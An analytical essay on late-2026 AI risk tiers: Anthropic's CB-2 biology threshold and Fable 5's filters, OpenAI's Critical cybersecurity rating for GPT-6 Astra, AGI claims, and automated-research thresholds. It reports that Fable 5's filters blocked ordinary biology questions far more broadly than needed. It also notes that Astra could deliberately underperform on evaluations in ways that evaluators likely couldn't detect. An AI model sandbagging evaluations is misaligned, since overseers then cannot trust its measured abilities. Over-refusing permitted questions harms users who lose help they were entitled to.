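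Anthropic may have had other reasons to avoid declaring Mythos 5 a CB-2 model. For models at that tier, it recommends that the industry protect weights well enough to resist very capable attackers. It admits that a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's unfiltered abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Declaring the model CB-2 would therefore have meant announcing that Anthropic fell short of its own recommendation. Version 3 left this incentive to avoid the classification in place, though no evidence shows that it influenced the verdict.

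Separating the label from the safeguards makes "CB-2" more informative if Anthropic uses it only for models it believes have the ability. But Version 3.4 promises the wider filters only at CB-2, so using them on a borderline model is now at Anthropic's discretion, and the company could remove them without breaking that promise.

### What caution cost Fable 5's users

In February, Anthropic had doubted whether wider biology filters were worth having. It warned that blocking everything relevant to new weapons could seriously hold back useful research, and that there might be no way to make the risk very low without trade-offs society shouldn't accept.

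Four months later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company did this knowingly, because a precise filter takes time to build and waiting for one would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad.

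When a question to Fable 5 was blocked in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker Claude model answered it and the user saw a notice. Software developers who connected to Fable 5 directly got a refusal by default. An app user asking about a blood test therefore got a somewhat worse answer, while a company that had built a medical product on the model might have had to redesign it.

On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the filter. It rewrote the rules that define harmful content, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the filter on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the new filter sent biology questions to the weaker model about 85% less often. By Anthropic's new standard, most of the earlier blocks had been unnecessary.

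The update mainly helped patients, students and doctors. Fable 5 still hands over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic concedes that it isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. These are hard cases because the same work can be used to treat people or to harm them. For example, researchers developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, by isolating parts of a snake venom that sharply lowers blood pressure. Anthropic's answer is to give vetted scientists access with looser filters, which should help established laboratories more than independent researchers with no institution to vouch for them.

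Narrowing a filter can also strengthen the case for keeping it. Under the cost rule described earlier, the chance of danger needed to justify a safeguard is proportional to the safeguard's cost. Suppose the original filter was justified only if the model had at least a 4% chance of being dangerous. If the update removed 85% of the cost and none of the protection, a 0.6% chance would be enough.

Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use questions, but it doesn't publish how many the filter misses. Blocking nearly everything for two months was defensible because the company thought the model could give attackers help they couldn't find elsewhere. A permanent block would have been much harder to defend, especially since nobody could say how much of the danger it removed.

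### Warning levels between the tiers

An article on gentic.news argues that the current arrangement is biased towards a verdict of "not crossed", and proposes adding warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2 so that uncertain evidence would count towards caution instead.

CB-2 shows this bias clearly. To cross it, a model has to replace a world-leading specialist across a whole project, and nobody can safely run that project as a test. Evidence that a model helps with part of the work will always fall short of the definition, so a developer can collect more and more worrying results without its policy ever requiring a response.

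Warning levels could describe something easier to observe. The first might cover models that make expert teams much faster, and the second might cover models that replace a top specialist at a single stage. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 had probably reached the first level and possibly the second. Wider filters could start at the first level, and stronger protection against theft could start at the second.

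Google's alert thresholds and tracked capability levels are similar, but neither fills this gap. An alert doesn't trigger a fixed set of safeguards, and the tracked level for CBRN weapons doesn't cover helping experts with very harmful attacks, which was the source of the doubt about Mythos 5.

However, adding levels would create more borderline cases. Anthropic moved away from preset safety levels partly because it kept finding models that it couldn't place. A level based on expert ratings would also need rules for handling disagreement. The three chemists' scores for Mythos 5.1 have a median of 3 but a mean of 2, so the choice of average could decide whether the model triggered a warning.

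Smaller steps would still make mistakes less serious. A developer that wrongly placed a model one warning level too low would leave out one safeguard rather than all the safeguards that separate CB-1 from CB-2. For Anthropic, the change would mostly formalize what it already did voluntarily with Fable 5, but it would require the company to do the same for the next borderline model.

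## Are the models now in the highest tiers still far from AGI?

Anthropic never established that Mythos 5 could replace the scarce experts that CB-2 describes. OpenAI faced a similar doubt about GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity abilities in August 2026 and settled it in 25 days. It then released a model that was in its most severe tier and that some people were already calling AGI.

### How OpenAI established that Astra was Critical

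A model reaches OpenAI's Critical tier in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinions. It had rated its previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High.

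OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But the flaws were already public, and OpenAI saw Astra solve one task by recalling a different published flaw. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public only between June and August. Astra scored 39% on it and Sol scored 5.5%. The perfect score had exaggerated Astra's ability, but the improvement over Sol was real and very large.

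The most persuasive evidence came from trials on real software. In a laboratory, OpenAI had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours. Both attacks used previously unreported flaws.

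On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. These trials came much closer to testing the threshold itself than the biological evidence from 2025 did. A company can let a model attack its own copy of a browser, see whether the attack works and report the flaws to the browser's maker, but it cannot let a novice try to build a biological weapon. This is probably one reason OpenAI resolved its doubt within a month, while Anthropic was still unsure about the lower biological threshold nine months after it first activated ASL-3.

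The decision still required some judgement, because the threshold is success against "many" well-protected critical systems and OpenAI describes only two targets in its own expert-led trials. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. A strict reader could say that OpenAI inferred Astra's ability to attack many such systems from its success on some.

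OpenAI released Astra on September 3, after judging that its safeguards were good enough. The version for general users refuses the most advanced cybersecurity tasks.

In 2025, part of the gap between risk tiers and AGI ladders came from doubt about what the models could do. Such doubt explains very little of Astra's Critical rating, because OpenAI found that the model met the threshold. If Astra is still far from AGI, the reason must be that the tier covers only one kind of ability.

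### Cybersecurity jumped while biology barely moved

The ratings of OpenAI's recent models support that explanation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the ratings OpenAI gave a newer pair of models in November.

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | High | Below High |
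| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | High |

OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6 Astra in biology was again a precaution. On some of the tests for Critical, Astra scored about the same as Sol. In predicting whether altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble, Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529, while the threshold for Critical was 0.600. Astra was better at predicting how small changes affect a protein, scoring 0.40 to Sol's 0.30, but the threshold was 0.60. Outside testers at SecureBio found that Astra did about as well as Sol on questions about human pathogens and worse on another set of biology questions.

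Astra was therefore about seven times as good as Sol on new software flaws, and about as good as Sol at much of biology. Its general ability improved modestly, with a score of 166 on Epoch AI's general index compared with 162 for Sol, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Scores on different tests don't share a unit, so these gains aren't strictly comparable. But if the tiers simply tracked general ability, it would be surprising for cybersecurity to improve so much and biology so little.

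The biology scores could be too low if the model deliberately did badly. OpenAI tested whether Astra could do this when told to, and concluded that evaluators probably couldn't catch it reliably. That doesn't mean Astra held back in the biology tests. Mowshowitz has the same worry about GPT-6.2, whose scores on the tests for High fell slightly. He doubts that the new models belong in Critical for biology, but he isn't sure.

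Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches High in AI self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. To reach Critical, a model must fully automate AI research, shown either by outperforming human research scientists or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

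OpenAI tested Astra on 41 real bugs from its research experiments. Experienced researchers had taken hours or days to fix them. Astra solved 78%, below OpenAI's threshold for High. It also beat Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model, but OpenAI noted that this doesn't show it could design and run training at the largest scale.

Ten weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model rated High in self-improvement that OpenAI had released outside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) notes that this rating separates it from GPT-6.2 Sol. Sol, the smaller model, reached the most severe tier for hacking but did not reach High, a lower tier, for self-improvement.

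### Who says AGI has arrived?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) compares this statement with the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. But Axios reported that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and Information Age quoted him as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun.

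Astra's scores in OpenAI's own launch results vary widely. It scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult math problems, and helped improve a long-studied result about the gaps between prime numbers. But it scored 41% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work, and 59% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use. It also trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by about eight points on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of hard academic questions. These scores can't show whether Astra meets the charter's definition, because they don't include how well people would do at the same tasks.

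The two best-known attempts to compare recent models with people gave very different impressions.

#### New games

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting for puzzle skill, and reports that people can solve every game.

Astra's score depended on how ARC Prize let it remember what it had done. It scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models and let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% in the other setup, where it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and use OpenAI's method for condensing long conversations.

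The widely reported result that Astra used fewer moves than the median player on 96% of levels comes from the more generous setup. Astra used about half as many moves per level on average, which is impressive because the human figure counts only players who finished the level. ARC Prize had wrongly expected the number of moves to keep distinguishing people from AI.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The narrowness of the games is one reason not to call Astra AGI. The lower score is another, because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup.

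The 37-point difference between the setups suggests that memory, GPT-5's worst domain on the Hendrycks scale, is still a weakness that software has to make up for. OpenAI has added similar software to its coding product, where Astra can keep notes and search earlier parts of a long job. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably dismiss such features as workarounds, but it would be reasonable to count them if all that matters is what the whole system can do.

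#### Ordinary office work

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work, using the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, that require a model to gather context and use tools. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%.

The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, Epoch AI, 2026) covered six models, including newer versions of both. None met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tied on Epoch AI's general index.

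The models struggled more with judgement than with basic skills. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

This is the best evidence against the claim that current models already meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. A system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work should meet the employee standard on at least some of a research group's tasks. But the evidence comes from one small organisation with unusual work and probably high standards. An average of 82% could also be very useful to an employer who has someone to fix the rest.

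Progress on these tasks may be fast. In February, an Epoch AI researcher tried to automate their own job with AI, which failed every task, though the researcher expected that to change by the end of the decade. If the October and November tests are comparable, the score of Anthropic's best public model rose 17 points in about a month.

#### Verdicts and definitions

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. Mollick's standard is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. This standard excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most complete jobs. Mollick still finds areas where the model falls well behind people, but says these gaps are harder to describe because they no longer consist of simple errors.

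*'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, which implies that it isn't here yet. By AGI, he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He has also proposed the "Einstein Test", a test of whether an AI that knew only the physics of 1911 could come up with general relativity, which very few people could pass.

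Information Age interviewed two Australian sceptics. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and expects it to fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. This is a prediction, not a test result, but it would be easy to check. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney says nobody can judge the claim because AGI has no stable definition or measure.

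| Who | Verdict | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman | The AGI era has probably begun | Personal judgement, with no test named |
| ARC Prize | Real progress, but no claim of AGI | Learning any human skill as efficiently as a human |
| Epoch AI | No model meets its employee standard on any task | The quality it expects from its own staff (not a definition of AGI) |
| Mollick | Almost AGI | Matching most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer |
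| Hassabis | Two to three years away | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities |
| Walsh | Not AGI | All human cognitive abilities |
| Johnson | Nobody can judge | No stable definition exists |

Johnson's objection matters less once someone has chosen a definition, because evidence can then count for or against the claim. The Epoch AI results count against AGI in the charter's sense, and reliable failure at even one thing every healthy adult can do would count against it in Walsh's sense. Neither kind of evidence would disprove Mollick's "almost".

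OpenAI also has a financial interest in the answer. The company is preparing to go public, and Walsh thinks it needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but has also suggested that it is "sort of" here.

The public evidence suggests that the strongest models of late 2026 are not AGI by the more demanding definitions, but "far from AGI" no longer describes them well. In 2025, a quick look at GPT-5's results was enough to find several abilities it lacked entirely. The remaining weaknesses are mostly in judgement, originality and work that depends on a lot of context, which experts need a long time to grade.

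### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

Some risk tiers require a much wider range of abilities than the tiers for hacking or biology. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, because that field probably suits current models best and is easier to assess. It is also worried that faster AI research could make all the other dangers arrive sooner.

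A model meets the threshold if it passes either of two tests.

Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the competitive cost.

The "doubling the pace" condition requires Anthropic to see or expect AI progress at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automated research must also plausibly be a major cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

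Doubling the pace of progress is harder than it may sound, because it means fitting two years of gains into one. If a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods each year, the combined improvement is 9 times. At double the pace, it would be 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic warns that making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily achieve this, because doubling research input doesn't always double progress.

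A model needs a wide range of abilities to replace the research staff. Researchers choose questions, write and fix code, run experiments for weeks, notice suspicious results, and use what they have learned to decide what to do next. If a model could do all of this except choose good questions, some of the staff would keep their jobs.

The test based on pace requires less. It measures how fast the field or the company progresses, so a model could pass it despite large gaps in its abilities. For example, a model that was excellent at writing code and fixing experiments but poor at having ideas might double the rate of progress if people supplied the ideas.

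### Does any model meet it?

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, does not identify any model that meets either test. Public evidence suggests that the released models don't pass the staff test. In Epoch AI's trial, Fable 5.2 fell short of the employee standard on every task, and the models were weak at things research scientists do all the time, such as having new ideas and recognising which findings matter. Anthropic could have stronger models that it hasn't released, and its own research may suit AI better than Epoch AI's does.

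The pace of progress is harder to judge from outside, but it can be roughly calculated from Epoch AI's general index. The index rose 27 points in the 32 months between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, then 13 points in the nine and a half months between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, which Lee puts at 166. The second rise was about 1.6 times as fast as the first.

This is less than double, and Anthropic's comparison is stricter because it uses the fastest sustained rate, not the average. But the index covers only released models, and the result depends on which models are chosen as start and end points. Anthropic can also declare the threshold met when it expects a doubling, before one is observed. Progress seems to have sped up, but the calculation doesn't show that it has passed Anthropic's test.

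OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra in self-improvement doesn't settle the question either. The rating corresponds to giving every researcher a very good assistant, which is much less than replacing them all. GPT-6.2 Astra received it in the same month that it failed to meet Epoch AI's employee standard on a single task. Both findings can be true because an assistant can be extremely useful for debugging while a person decides what is worth studying.

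Anthropic has acknowledged that it might make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for research. Without them, its models could take over more and more of the work before they reached a new tier under its policy.

### Which tiers require something close to AGI?

The highest tier in one domain can demand less breadth than a lower tier in another.

| Tier | What a model must do | Can it get there well short of AGI? |
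|---|---|---|
| High in biology, or CB-1 | Help a novice make a known weapon | Yes |
| Critical in cybersecurity | Find and exploit new flaws in well-protected systems alone, or plan and carry out new attacks | Yes in principle |
| High in AI self-improvement | Greatly help every researcher | Probably |
| CB-2 | Replace scarce weapons specialists on a well-funded team | Probably |
| Anthropic's research threshold, by pace | Help double the rate of AI progress | Possibly |
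| Anthropic's research threshold, by staff, or Critical in AI self-improvement by outperforming scientists | Do all the work of AI researchers | Probably not |

The case that a model could reach Critical in cybersecurity while far from AGI rests more on the wording of the threshold than on Astra. The threshold doesn't require a model to understand a contract, remember a colleague or plan a research project, so a specialised system could meet it. But nobody has shown this with a system that was plainly far from AGI. Astra, the first model to reach the tier, is a very capable general model and was also the first that OpenAI's president linked to the arrival of AGI.

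This may not be a coincidence. To break into a browser without help, Astra had to work for more than a day, recover from failed attempts and keep track of what it had learned. Many professional jobs require the same abilities. Training models to do long, independent work should therefore bring progress towards both the hacking tier and AGI, even though neither requires the other.

CB-2 is more specialised, but to reach it a model would still need to be reliable across several stages of a long project. The models Anthropic tested failed mainly because of poor strategic judgement and a lack of new ideas, and Epoch AI found similar weaknesses in ordinary office work. If developers fix those weaknesses across all fields, a model could approach CB-2 and AGI at about the same time, but if they fix them only in biology, it could reach CB-2 first.

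An AI that replaced every AI researcher might still not be a complete AGI, because it could do the job through text and code, without seeing, hearing or reacting quickly. On the Hendrycks scale, a system with no points for vision, hearing or speed could score at most 70%. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, but only 44 of those points came from the other domains. To replace every researcher, an AI would need nearly full marks in those other domains. That includes memory for new experience, which GPT-5 lacked, unless the AI had a workaround good enough to replace it.

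A company with a model that fully automated AI research could use it to work on vision, hearing and whatever else was missing, so the remaining gap to AGI might not last long. Such a model would probably be either close to AGI already or able to help build it soon afterwards. By contrast, a model can stay in the High tier for biology for years without bringing AGI any closer.
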